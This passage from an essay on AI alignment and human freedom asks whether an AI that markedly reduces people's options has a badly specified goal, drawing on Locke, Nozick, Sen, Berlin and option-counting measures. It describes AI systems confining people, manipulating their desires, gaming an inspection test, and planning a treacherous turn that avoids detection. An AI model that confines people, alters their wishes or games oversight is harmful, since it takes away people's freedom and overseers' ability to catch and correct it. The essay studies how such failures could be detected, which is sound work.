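Heitzig and Potham have a good reply to the simplest version of this problem. Their measure counts only goals a person can achieve, so an option the AI always blocks adds nothing. If the AI would never let her join the order, she has seven options instead of eight, or 2.81 bits instead of 3. They argue that the AI would therefore obey eventually. But their proof assumes an AI that gives no weight to her future power. An AI that did would compare a gain of 0.19 bits now with a much larger loss for the rest of her life if she joined. Whether it let her join would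 depend on how much weight it gave the future and how likely it thought she was to join.

Concern for later options can also bring back the safety bans. Suppose a woman has eight things to do each day and hill walking would be a ninth, adding 0.17 bits. She has 10,000 days left, and a fatal fall would take away about 3 bits for each of them, or 30,000 in total. An AI that added up the bits would forbid any walk with a risk of death above roughly 1 in 177,000. It would be less strict than the humanoids, since it would have no reason to remove the doorknobs. But it would give the walk value only as one more option, however much she loved the hills.

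An AI could also raise the score by supplying options that nobody cares about. A locked room with ten light switches has 1,024 possible patterns of light, or 10 bits, while eight different ways of life give 3 bits. The formulas count the patterns because each is a distinguishable state that a person inside can reliably bring about. Philosophers who try to rank sets of options face the same difficulty.

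Heitzig and Potham address one form of this problem. Their AI would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. In their model the best number of options is about (*e*^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number is 19, but she would then pick the right option only about 53 per cent of the time. With five options she would be right 83 per cent of the time, and many people would prefer that. Raising ζ to 5 would reduce the best number to about five. This limit would not remove the light switches, though, because she can operate each of them without error.

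The better answer is to leave the light patterns out of the set of possible goals, or to give them very little weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest drawing the set from what language models have learned about human goals in general, and mention weighting each goal by how likely it is that a person has it. This would probably deal with the switches, but somebody would have to estimate what people want, which is part of what the approach was meant to avoid. Unusual goals, such as joining an enclosed order, would be the most likely to be left out or given too little weight.

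Proponents also suggest combining the two methods. Du and colleagues note that their goal-inferring assistant could have escaped its deadlock by switching to empowerment, which would have moved the block off the goal. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes that an AI should give more weight to preserving a person's options when it is less sure of her preferences. A copilot of this kind would help a player land once it was clear that she wanted to. The woman who wants to join the order is a harder case, because an AI might never become sure enough to help with a decision she can't reverse, which would have the same effect as refusing.

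Kanwal and Tran add that counting states of the outside world is not enough, because an AI can also narrow what a person believes and is able to value, as with the woman who lost her wish to walk by the river. Changing her this way would not raise the score of Heitzig and Potham's AI, but it would not necessarily lower it either, because the score depends on what she could do if she wanted to. Kanwal and Tran want an AI to preserve this inner flexibility too, but they give formulas only for their other constraints on an AI's influence.

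## A person content in a locked room

An AI that preserves people's options counts a locked door as a loss even if nobody wants to go through it. Whether it is a loss is an old question. In the chapter "Of Power" in *An Essay concerning Human Understanding*, the philosopher John Locke imagines a man who is carried into a room while fast asleep and locked in with a person he has longed to see. He wakes and gladly stays. Locke says that the man stays voluntarily, because he prefers staying to leaving, but is not at liberty, because he could not leave if he wanted to.

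Locke used the case to separate liberty from willingness. He defined liberty as a person's power to act, or not act, as his mind chooses. Liberty therefore belongs to the person, not the will. Locke thought that asking whether the will is free made as little sense as asking whether sleep is swift or virtue square. His argument leaves open whether the man was worse off for being locked in. The same question arises for the woman with dementia who calls her locked care home "my place", and for any population that an AI has confined and made happy.

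### Hedonism and the experience machine

Hedonism about well-being is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. *Animal Morality* explains that, on this view, taking away someone's freedom cannot make them worse off unless they feel worse, either immediately or later. Locke's man is enjoying himself, so by this standard being locked in has not made him worse off so far. A hedonist can still object to most real confinement, because confined people tend to be bored and lonely and would have enjoyed themselves more outside. But these objections no longer apply if a machine keeps them as happy as they would have been anywhere else.

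The best-known argument against hedonism is the experience machine. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asks readers to imagine neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel. One of his reasons, which *Happiness, Psychology, and Degrees of Realism* quotes, is that people want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, because she has done nothing that could make her either.

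If everyone refused Nozick's machine, that would support the basic claim that someone can be worse off without feeling worse. Anyone who thinks that contented confinement is bad for the person confined has to accept this claim, which hedonists deny. But the refusal would not prove the further claim that a locked door harms a contented person, because Locke's man keeps much of what the machine would take away. He is awake, his companion is real, and he can be witty or unkind to her.

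### What people choose

Philosophers long assumed that almost everyone would refuse the machine. Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in a 2010 study described in The Chronicle of Higher Education. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives inside a machine, and to say whether they would like to return to reality. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

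*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013) tested Nozick's own scenario and then one about a stranger called Boris. Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had nearly all his best experiences, and must now choose one for good. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) presented later surveys in which one group considered a machine for themselves, and another considered the same machine after all their family and friends had plugged into machines of their own.

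| Choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine or refuse (Weijers) | 79 students | 84% |
| Stay in a machine or return to an undescribed life (De Brigard) | 24 students | 54% |
| Stay in a machine or return to prison (De Brigard) | 24 students | 13% |
| Stay in a machine or return to a millionaire's life (De Brigard) | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris's future, if the machine is more enjoyable (Weijers) | About 80 students | 45% |
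| Boris's future, if both lives are equally happy (Rowland) | 81 people online | 90% |
| Enter a machine or refuse (Weijers, 2018) | 140 people online | 58% |
| The same, after family and friends have plugged in (Weijers, 2018) | 101 people online | 32% |

Even when returning to reality meant being rich in Monaco, half of De Brigard's students did not want to. If people simply valued reality, most should have wanted to return. De Brigard attributes the result to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. People who believe they live in reality want to stay there, and many who imagine they have always lived in a machine want to stay in it. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) he also considers risk aversion.

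There is evidence for this bias, but it is weaker than summaries sometimes suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* contrasts the large majority who refuse Nozick's machine with the 13 per cent who would leave De Brigard's. But those students would have left the machine for a prison cell, which gave them a good reason to stay. A fairer comparison uses the students who were told nothing about their life outside the machine. The gap is then 30 percentage points instead of 71, and it is between different groups of students, one of them very small.

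Weijers's results also suggest status quo bias explains only part of the refusal. The share choosing the machine rose by about 40 points between Nozick's version and the story of Boris. Making the description clearer accounted for 16 of these points, and choosing for a stranger instead of oneself accounted for another 12. Having the stranger already spend half his time in the machine, the step aimed most directly at the status quo, added the last 12. Many people also rejected Nozick's machine for reasons his description rules out, such as the fear that it would break down. Philosophers seem to make this mistake too. Guido Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* reports failures to imagine the case as described in 46 per cent of philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of other people who did.

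*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) discusses the philosopher Basil Smith, who doubts that preferring the familiar is irrational. Smith holds that people are reasonably attached to particular friends and places, and would lose them by moving in either direction. This fits well with the 2018 surveys, in which most people would enter the machine once their families had gone, and with Locke's example, in which the man stays in the locked room because he likes the company.

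People's willingness to accept artificial pleasure also depends on how it is delivered. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of people would accept an experience machine but 53 per cent would accept a pill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the pill changes how someone feels without replacing the world she perceives, so taking it is a different choice from entering the machine. Bostrom's pleasure-centre electrodes also leave the perceived world in place, and people might resist them less than Nozick's argument suggests.

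Rowland's result is the most difficult for hedonists. When both lives were equally happy, 73 of 81 people said that Boris should choose the real one. "It makes no difference" was not an option, but when Rowland asked for their reasons, only one of the 73 said that the choice did not matter. However, someone who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters would also choose the real life, because Boris would lose no happiness and reality might be worth something. So the result suggests that people give reality some weight, but not necessarily much. Rowland thinks many people value both pleasure and reality, and would give up reality for enough pleasure.

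Status quo bias makes it harder to trust people's word that they are content with confinement. When De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already living in a simulation they had never agreed to enter, about half said they would want to stay. If an AI confined people first and asked them afterwards, many who would have refused at the start might say they wanted to stay.

### Preferences and sour grapes

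According to desire satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) presents one argument for these theories, based on the philosopher Peter Railton's requirement that whatever is good for someone must be connected to what she values. Under this requirement, it is hard to explain why being unable to leave is bad for a contented prisoner who does not care about leaving.

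But he might care about being free to leave even while he wants to stay. The lock would then frustrate that desire even if he never tried the door, because under these theories, merely believing he was free to leave would not satisfy it. He might also change his mind. If there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that he starts wanting to go, there is about a 40 per cent chance that he will within ten hours. An AI that serves his desires could deal with this risk by unlocking the door, or by making sure he never wants to leave.

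Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), explained why the second method is suspect. His title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, which is one formed because the better option was unavailable. Elster asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have already shrunk to fit what people can get. He objected to desires that change without the person noticing, as the fox's did, so his objection does not apply to a Stoic who deliberately trains herself to want less.

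Elster also pointed out that if someone is free to leave and still wants to stay, the lack of an alternative cannot be what makes him want to stay. This suggests unlocking the door and seeing whether he leaves. De Brigard's results are a reason for caution, because habit might keep a person inside for a while. Stronger evidence that he wants to be there would be if he spent a month elsewhere and then came back.

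Critics reply that discounting adaptive preferences permits paternalism. Whoever decides that a woman's contentment does not count claims to know what is good for her better than she does, as Williamson's humanoids also claim. Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), objects that people too readily use the idea to dismiss disabled people who say their lives are good. Almost everyone's preferences also adapt to some extent. A man who once hoped to play professional football and now loves coaching children has not necessarily deceived himself.

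Paternalism is a good objection to overriding what people say, but a much weaker one to restoring their options. Dragging Locke's man out of the room would be paternalistic, but unlocking the door would not, since he could still stay. The hard cases arise when the lock also protects someone, such as a woman with dementia who might walk into traffic. Neither her contentment nor the suspicion that she has merely adapted to confinement can settle whether the door should stay locked.

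### Capabilities and open doors

The economist Amartya Sen developed the capability approach partly because of such doubts about contentment. He distinguished a person's functionings, what she actually does and is, from her capability, the range of functionings she could achieve. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat. Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to take pleasure in small comforts, so a measure of satisfaction can miss how few options they have.

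Capability is close to what earlier sections called an option set, but it covers only things people have reason to value, so ten light switches would add little to it. Sen left open which capabilities matter most, but Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten in *Women and Human Development* (2000). It includes being able to move freely from place to place, to play, and to form and reflect critically on one's own idea of a good life. Locke's man cannot move freely, and the approach counts that directly as a loss, however much he enjoys himself. It does not require him to go anywhere, because Nussbaum wants governments to secure capabilities and generally leave adults to decide whether to use them.

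Isaiah Berlin came to a similar view about freedom. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) he had described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants. He later noticed that, under that definition, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to want less. In his introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969), he wrote that freedom depends on how many doors are open, not on which ones a person wishes to go through. The 2014 legal test for older and disabled people disregarded contentment for much the same reason.

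Philip Pettit accepts this argument but thinks it goes further than Berlin realised. In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), he argues that if a prisoner cannot make himself free by learning to like his cell, he cannot do so by charming the guard either. A charmed guard might open every door but could still close them whenever he liked. For Pettit, a person is free only if nobody has that kind of uncontrolled power over her choices. A woman in a house run by an AI would then be unfree even if the AI opened the door every time she asked, unless she or her fellow citizens could control the AI. This demanding standard would count against any AI that could confine people and that they could not correct, however well it behaved.

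Neither Berlin nor Pettit has to say that Locke's man is worse off overall. Berlin insisted that freedom is one value among several and that people sometimes reasonably give some of it up. He would say that the man's enjoyable evening does not cancel his loss of freedom.

### Changing the desire instead of the door

Suppose the woman who walks by the river every evening rates the walk at 9 and an evening indoors at 6. An AI meant to keep her safe and satisfied could lock the door and leave her disappointed. It could also leave the door open and use persuasion or drugs to lower her rating of the walk to 3. She would then choose to stay indoors, believing this was the best evening available.

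The views that most clearly condemn locking a person in have trouble explaining what is wrong when the door is open but someone has manipulated her into staying. Berlin measures freedom by how many doors are open to her, and that number has not changed. Most of her capabilities also seem intact. Even Elster's account does not quite fit, because the fox stops wanting grapes it cannot reach, whereas she can still reach the river. Elster treated manipulation by someone else as a separate problem.

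Adding up satisfied desires gives an even stranger result. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines making someone addicted to a harmless drug that gives no pleasure but is always available. Every morning he strongly desires a dose and takes one. If each satisfied desire adds a point to his life, the addiction adds 365 points a year, yet hardly anyone would welcome it. Parfit suggests giving more weight to a person's preferences about her life as a whole. The woman's wish for a life that includes the river would then matter more than her many small, satisfied wishes to stay in her chair.

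This helps only if the AI has not altered that larger wish too. A preference theorist can object to such an alteration by appealing to the preferences she had before the AI influenced them, which Hibbard's later design uses. But people also change for good reasons. Her earlier self might have rejected a life with children or without alcohol that she now values, and nobody would say those changes wronged her. A more promising standard is whether she could have noticed and resisted the influence, and whether she would accept it now if she learned how it worked. Nussbaum's capability for critical reflection offers similar protection, since drugs that stopped the woman from questioning her own wishes would take that capability away.

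Nozick also imagined a transformation machine, which would turn people into whatever sort of person they wanted to be. *Achievement and Enhancement* reports that he thought many would be reluctant to use even this machine, because it would leave them no limits to strive against. The woman has a stronger reason to object, since the AI has turned her into the sort of person that suits its own goal.

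### Which theories would call it a failure

These views therefore disagree about both an AI that locks a contented woman in and an AI that removes her wish to go out.

| View | Contented behind a locked door | Door open, wish to leave removed |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No loss if she is as happy as she would be outside | No loss, on the same condition |
| Her present desires | No loss, unless she wants to be free to leave | No loss |
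| Her desires before the AI's influence | A loss if she would have objected | A loss if she would have objected |
| Capability approach | A loss | A loss if she can no longer reflect on how to live |
| Berlin's open doors | Less freedom | No change in the number of doors |
| Pettit's uncontrolled power | Less freedom | Less freedom, unless she controls the AI's power |

Whether an AI is misaligned is a separate question, which depends on what the people who set its goal wanted. If convinced hedonists told an AI to make everyone happy, and it did so by confining everyone, they would have no reason to reject the result. Most people are probably not convinced hedonists. If they asked an AI for happiness and it locked them in a pleasant room, they would reject the outcome, and it would be a perverse instantiation even if hedonism were true and nobody was worse off.

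An AI could respect this disagreement in a case like Locke's by unlocking the door. The man loses nothing if he really wants to stay, and he gains something valuable if Sen or Berlin is right. Rowland's participants could choose reality for Boris on similar grounds, since he lost no happiness by it. The argument is much weaker when the lock prevents injuries, because an AI then has to decide how much safety to give up for an open door.

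## Whether restricted activity works as a test

If an AI pursuing a stated value markedly reduces what people can do, this suggests that its makers specified the value badly. An inspector could apply this test without first deciding what makes a life go well, for example by asking why an AI has locked a door. Pan and colleagues' anomaly detectors compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, but this test measures effects on people, so an inspector could use it even where no trusted system exists.

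The word "causes" excludes cases where someone loses options for a reason other than the AI, such as a woman who gives up walking because she has broken her leg. "Badly" means that the stated value differs from the intended one in a way that explains the result.

### Proof, warning or prompt

A marked fall in human activity does not prove that an AI has a bad goal, because an AI with a sound goal could also cause one by enforcing a lawful quarantine.

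A more modest claim is that a marked fall in human activity is some evidence that an AI has a bad goal. This is true only if such falls are more common under AIs with bad goals than under AIs with sound ones. There is good reason to expect this, because an AI whose goal leaves out the pleasure of a walk will forbid the walk however small the risk. But nobody has measured how often either kind of AI restricts people, so the claim is still a hypothesis.

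The weakest claim is that a marked fall in human activity should prompt an investigation. If overlooking a bad goal is 100 times as bad as holding an inquiry, an inquiry is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad goal is above 1 per cent. It may be worthwhile even if the goal is sound, because people who have lost options deserve an explanation.

### Counting options

All three claims require some way to tell that options have fallen. The simplest is to count them, and there is a surprisingly good argument for doing so. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking sets of options by the freedom they offer:

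- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets that contain only one option offer the same freedom.
- Strict monotonicity: two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The example of the woman with sixteen hours to fill shows how these axioms lead to counting options. By the axiom about no-choice situations, being able only to rest offers as much freedom as being able only to walk in the hills. Adding cooking to both keeps them equal, so rest and cooking together offer as much freedom as hills and cooking. For the same reason, cooking alone offers as much freedom as visiting friends alone, and adding the hills to both shows that hills and cooking are equal to hills and friends. Rest and cooking therefore offer as much freedom as hills and friends. Repeating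 these steps makes any two sets of the same size equal, and strict monotonicity ranks larger sets above smaller ones, so only the number of options matters.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this principle "naive". *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) recounts the transport example they used to illustrate the problem. One person can travel only by train and another only by blue car, so they have equal freedom. If each also gets a red car, independence requires them to remain equal. But the first person can now travel by train or car, while the second has gained only a choice of car colour. By the same reasoning, a machine could replace the woman's four activities with a bed, a sofa, an armchair and a hammock without changing the count.

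Basteck and Lojkine reduce the problem by counting two outcomes as different only if the person could care which one she gets. They study mechanisms, such as voting systems or rules for allocating school places, in which people report what they want and nobody gains by lying. A person's "menu" is the set of outcomes she could bring about by reporting different preferences while everyone else's reports stay the same. In a majority vote where everyone agrees, she gets what she wants, but her menu contains only one outcome because her vote can't change the result.

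One of their results supports the test directly. It assumes that any outcome could be somebody's favourite. Under that assumption, a new mechanism leaves a person at least as well off as the old one, whatever she and everybody else want, if and only if it never removes anything from her menu. So if an AI takes away one of her options, she would be worse off under some preferences she could have had, though she may not actually have them. But an inspector who has no idea what she prefers, and treats every order of preference as equally likely, would give a menu with one of four possible activities only a 25 per cent chance of including her favourite.

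This is the best defence of counting. It works when the inspector knows very little about the person and gets weaker as he learns what she likes.

### Taking account of differences

An obvious improvement is to put similar options in groups and count the groups. *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2002) describes a method that uses as few groups as possible, where all the options within a group must be similar to one another. In the paper's example, a new left-wing party adds a good deal of diversity if the existing parties are four on the right and one in the centre, but very little if there are already four on the left. By this method, a thousand patterns of light in a locked room would probably count as one option.

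Grouping can also hide a real loss. Suppose a woman can walk in the hills, walk by the river or swim in the river. The riverside walk resembles the hill walk because both are walks, and it resembles the swim because both take her to the river. The hill walk and the swim are not alike, so the three activities need two groups. If an AI takes away the riverside walk, the remaining activities still need two groups, so the measure does not change even if she took that walk every evening.

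Somebody must also decide which options count as similar. Bossert and colleagues think objective judgement or social norms could settle this for their purposes, without asking each person's opinion. That is reasonable for political parties, whose tax policies anyone can compare, but less so for hills, which may all look alike to an inspector and completely different to someone who has walked them for decades.

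Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, instead count only "essential" options, meaning those whose removal would reduce a person's freedom. One way to identify an essential option is to ask whether a reasonable person might consider it the best available. Their rule compares two sets by pooling their options, identifying which are essential in the pool, and counting how many of those each set contains. If every option is essential, this is the same as counting all the options in each set.

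The rule can rank options in a circle. Suppose a woman could have a hill walk, or cooking and the piano, or three different paths round the garden. The garden paths are worth having if she has no hill walk, but none is essential if she has the hill walk. The three garden paths then beat cooking and the piano by three to two, and cooking and the piano beat the hill walk by two to one, but the hill walk beats the garden paths by one to nil. An AI could replace her hill walk with cooking and the piano, then replace those with the garden paths. An inspector who checked each change would record two improvements, although comparing the garden paths directly with the hill walk would show that she had lost freedom.

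More elaborate measures have not produced an agreed answer. *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004) examined several ways of making a ranking reflect how different the options are, and found that each led to an impossibility result, meaning that no ranking can satisfy all the conditions imposed on it. An inspector may do better to use two or three simple measures and look closely at cases where their results differ.

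### Freedom to leave

The acid test from the Cheshire West case avoids counting options by focusing on one, moving out for good. This is a sensible shortcut because someone who can leave can usually regain many other options by going elsewhere.

The question is also fairly easy to answer. The International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* (2026) notes that healthcare practitioners relied on the acid test to decide when legal safeguards applied. Few would have had time to classify a resident's activities by similarity.

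But a yes-or-no question cannot measure how much somebody has lost. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues identified the same weakness in a penalty that some researchers had used to make AI agents cautious (*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, 2018). The penalty reaches its maximum as soon as an agent does anything irreversible, so it is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Similarly, once an AI has stopped a woman from moving out, the result of the acid test would not change if the AI also took away her visitors, her books and her piano. The test would also be of little use if there were nowhere else to go, as when the humanoids run every planet.

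After the UK Supreme Court overruled Cheshire West in June 2026, freedom to leave was still relevant but no longer decisive. The judges applied their new approach to the original facts and held that MIG and MEG had not been deprived of their liberty. They expressed doubt about P's case but did not decide it.

### What the measures show about the sixteen-hour day

The sixteen-hour model makes it possible to compare two measures with what the woman's day is worth to her. One is the number of activities she does. The other is the entropy of her time use,

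*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of her day that she spends on each activity. It is 0 bits if she does one thing all day and 2 bits if she divides her time equally among four. Empowerment is also measured in bits, but it depends on how far her actions influence what happens, which a timetable does not record.

| Plan | Activities | Entropy (bits) | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours of each activity | 4 | 2.00 | 9.2 |
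| Her best day | 4 | 1.90 | 9.4 |
| Hills banned | 3 | 1.50 | 7.8 |
| Hills and driving banned | 2 | 0.83 | 5.1 |
| Confined to resting | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Patched: an hour of each activity required | 4 | 0.99 | 7.9 |

Both measures identify total confinement. The count misses the patched day, because one hour in the hills counts as much as five. Entropy does better, falling by 48 per cent between her best day and the patched one, but an inspector who investigated only falls of more than half would still let the patched day through.

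Entropy is also a poor guide to how serious a loss is. The patched day and the day with two bans have similar entropies, 0.99 and 0.83, but the patched day is worth far more to her. If she came to love writing and spent fourteen hours a day on a novel and two resting, the entropy would be only 0.54, even though no machine was involved.

That last case shows that what people do with their time can differ from what they are allowed to do. The novelist could go to the hills whenever she liked, but a prisoner whose guards march him through four activities for four hours each would score the full 2 bits despite having no freedom.

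Measures of options and measures of activity are most useful together. If a woman has fewer options and also does less, she may have been confined, and the inspector should check whether she is locked in. If her options are the same but she does much less, the cause might be persuasion or drugs, but it might also be illness, grief or an absorbing book. If she has fewer options but spends her days as before, she may be like Locke's man, who can no longer leave but wants to stay.

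### False alarms

Quarantine is the simplest false positive. Measuring over a longer period would help, because ten days indoors is less than 3 per cent of a year, and quarantine may save some people from illnesses that would have restricted them for much longer. But a long period would also hide a short confinement that nobody had approved.

With children, whether a restriction is alarming depends on their age. If a father asks an AI to keep his two-year-old safe, and it locks the stair gate and the medicine cupboard, the child has lost options that no sensible parent would restore. The same locks would be alarming if the child were fourteen. An inspector could compare the child with others of the same age, but that would miss a restriction that AI systems had already imposed on every child. Comparing AR with other autistic men who need constant supervision has the same flaw, because it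 makes his own supervision look normal.

People also choose to restrict themselves. Suppose a gambler asks an AI to block his payments to betting sites for six months and to ignore him if he changes his mind. In the third month he begs it to lift the block, and it refuses. He has fewer options than he wants, but the AI is doing what he told it to. The restriction is still a good reason to ask who proposed the agreement and whether he understood it, since Williamson's humanoids also ask people to sign a contract.

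### What the test misses

The most serious false negatives are cases where people's desires have been altered, because counting their options doesn't detect the change. The woman who lost her wish to walk by the river could still walk there. She would spend her time differently, but that alone can't show whether she was manipulated or just changed her mind.

The test's failure to detect losses that fall on a minority is easier to fix, though the fix has a drawback. Suppose ten people have eight options each, and an AI takes seven from one person. The average falls from 8 to 7.3, or by about 9 per cent, which most people would not call marked. An average could also hide the car held on the ramp. Instead of relying on the average, an inspector could raise an alarm whenever any individual suffers a large loss.

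In a large population, however, somebody is always losing options for ordinary reasons such as illness or a new baby. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of this in any month, a group of 100 people has a 63 per cent chance of at least one such loss. The inspector therefore needs to know whether the AI caused a loss, which is much harder to establish than whether the loss happened. A sensible compromise would be to look for several people who have something in common, such as using the same ramp, and who lose the same options at about the same time.

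### Baselines and delays

Measuring a fall in human activity requires a baseline. Using the obvious one, people's activity before the AI arrived, means blaming the AI for changes it did not cause, and can even encourage it to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. To keep possibilities open, they penalised an agent if it became impossible to return to the starting state. Nobody can restore sushi that a customer has eaten, so the agent, on its way to an unrelated goal, took the dish off the belt and prevented the customer from eating it.

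The inspector could instead compare what people can do with what they could have done if the AI had done nothing. This removes the incentive to seize the sushi, but the inspector can then miss real restrictions. Suppose an AI cures a woman who would otherwise have been bedridden for life, then locks her in her house. She can still do more than she could have done without the AI, so the inspector would find no restriction.

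A third possibility, which Krakovna and colleagues favour for their penalty, is to compare the result of each action with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing at that moment. This would catch the AI when it locked the door. A penalty also adds up small losses over time, but an alarm that sounds only when options fall by 10 per cent in a month would never sound for an AI that removes 1 per cent a month, even after it had removed 45 per cent in five years. Comparing what people can do now with the most they have been able to do since the AI arrived would catch both the lock and the slow decline, though it would cause more false alarms as people aged.

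Some restrictions take time to appear. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt that will carry it over the edge, the vase is still intact at the next step. Krakovna and colleagues deal with this by simulating two futures, one after the agent acts and one as if it had not, with the agent doing nothing more in either, and comparing them throughout. That is easy in a small grid, but it would be much harder to predict what a town will be like twenty years after an AI persuades the council to close a bus route, when many people who drive today will be too old to drive.

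The measures can also be slow to change. If the woman starts with four hours of each activity and a machine gradually moves her time from walking in the hills to resting, entropy falls only from 2.00 to 1.95 by the time she has 2.6 hours of walking left, and to 1.50 when she has none. The number of activities stays at four until her last walk, so a count would give no warning. An AI planning a treacherous turn would be even harder to detect, because it would avoid restricting anyone until it was strong enough to stop them from objecting.

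### If developers train on the test

Goodhart's law applies to this test. If developers reward an AI for passing, the AI will look for the easiest way to pass. A machine minimising the woman's risk while keeping the count at four could give her one minute each of cooking, friends and hills, and almost sixteen hours of rest. That day would be worth 4.6 to her, hardly more than the 4.0 she gets from resting all day.

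Switching to entropy would expose this trick, because such a day has only 0.04 bits of entropy. But an AI that maximised entropy would make her spend four hours on each activity every day and stop her from spending longer on anything she enjoyed. This day would score 9.2 by the formula, which is quite good, but she would have no more say in it than the prisoner with the four activities. The test would then be another stated value that an AI could perversely instantiate.

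Developers can reduce this problem by keeping the test out of training and using it only for inspection. The test would still influence the systems if developers repeatedly discarded those that failed and kept those that passed. The surviving systems would increasingly be ones that restrict nobody or that restrict people in ways the test does not detect, and the test could not distinguish between the two. Inspectors would therefore need to change their measures from time to time and keep some secret from the developers.

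### How often an alarm is right

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when bad goals are rare. Suppose 50 systems out of 1,000 have bad goals, and the test detects 90 per cent of these but also flags 20 per cent of the other 950. It then gives 45 true alarms and 190 false ones, so only 19 per cent of its alarms are correct.

Failing the test raises the chance that a system has a bad goal from 5 per cent to 19, which is evidence but well short of proof. Passing is more informative, at least with these figures, since only 5 of the 765 systems that pass have bad goals.

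But a detection rate of 90 per cent is optimistic. Suppose half of the bad systems work by changing what people want, and the test detects only 10 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the rest. It would then catch 25 of the 50, and fewer than 12 per cent of its alarms would be correct. More than 3 per cent of the systems that passed would have bad goals, about five times the earlier share.

The result also depends on which systems inspectors test. If they test only systems that already look suspicious, and half of those have bad goals, 82 per cent of the alarms would be correct at the original error rates. These numbers are invented, and we cannot estimate real ones from the cases discussed so far, because people tell stories about systems that confined somebody and seldom about the many that did not.

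The Cheshire West test flagged many cases, and each one required an expensive investigation. Solicitors Journal recommends that councils now give priority to new referrals, authorisations that are about to expire, and cases where the person objects or the restrictions are severe. An AI inspectorate whose test flagged too many cases would need a similar system. Giving priority to people who object is humane and practical, but it means that anyone whose objections an AI has removed would be investigated last.

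### Questions to ask after an alarm

A quick second check could improve these odds considerably. Suppose a few questions confirm 80 per cent of the 45 true alarms and only 10 per cent of the 190 false ones. That would leave 36 true alarms and 19 false ones, so about two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be right, but the check would wrongly dismiss nine bad systems. Three questions seem most likely to help.

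An inspector should check who endorsed the restriction. If the people who set the goal wanted it, as they might with a quarantine, it is not a perverse instantiation. Their approval does not make it fair, since most drivers on a highway would happily endorse a rule that kept one car on the ramp. The inspector should therefore also ask the people who are restricted, or check that they had some way to challenge the decision. Agreement that people gave before the AI could influence them counts for more than agreement they gave afterwards.

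Solicitors Journal advises people assessing care home residents to list every restriction, including medication and what staff would do if the person tried to leave, and then to study how the person behaves over time, such as before and after outings. A single calm interview should not outweigh a pattern of distress, and compliance means little if a sedative may have suppressed an objection. These precautions would help if an AI had drugged somebody, but would help less if it had changed her wishes so completely that she was never distressed.

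It also matters whether anyone can reverse the restriction, and how quickly. An inspector can test a lock by opening it for a month and watching what the person does, but cannot reverse brain surgery to run the same test. An irreversible restriction deserves investigation sooner, because finding out later that it was a mistake would not help the person.

The inspector should also ask whether the stated value would score worse without the restriction. If it would, the AI had a reason to impose the restriction, and the goal itself is suspect. The score would worsen for the car held on the ramp, but also for a quarantine, since infections would rise if people went out. The inspector therefore learns why the restriction exists, but not whether it is wrong. The strongest sign of a perverse instantiation is a restriction that raises the score but that the people who set the goal would reject.

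The table applies the test to all seven cases.

| Case | Do people lose options? | Would the score fall without the restriction? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes that make people happy | Perhaps not | Yes | Probably a miss |
| Humanoids that guard people from harm | Yes, nearly everyone | Yes | Correct alarm |
| Car held on the ramp | Yes, a few people | Yes | Correct alarm if the test looks at individuals |
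| Belts in nursing homes | Yes | Perhaps not, in the long run | Alarm, but the goal may not be at fault |
| Language-model assistants | Rarely | Sometimes | Mostly silent, and misses flattery |
| Assistant that maximises one user's options | Sometimes, for bystanders | Sometimes | Correct alarm if the test includes bystanders |
| Contented man in a locked room | Yes | Not if he would stay anyway | Alarm, but people dispute whether he is worse off |

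The nursing-home belts show why the question about the score matters. If belts do not prevent injuries in the long run, a carer whose goal is safety would serve it better by removing them, so carers who use belts may be mistaken about what keeps people safe. In that case, better evidence about falls might be enough to get the belts removed. Better evidence about driving would not persuade the humanoids to allow it, because they are already right that it is dangerous.

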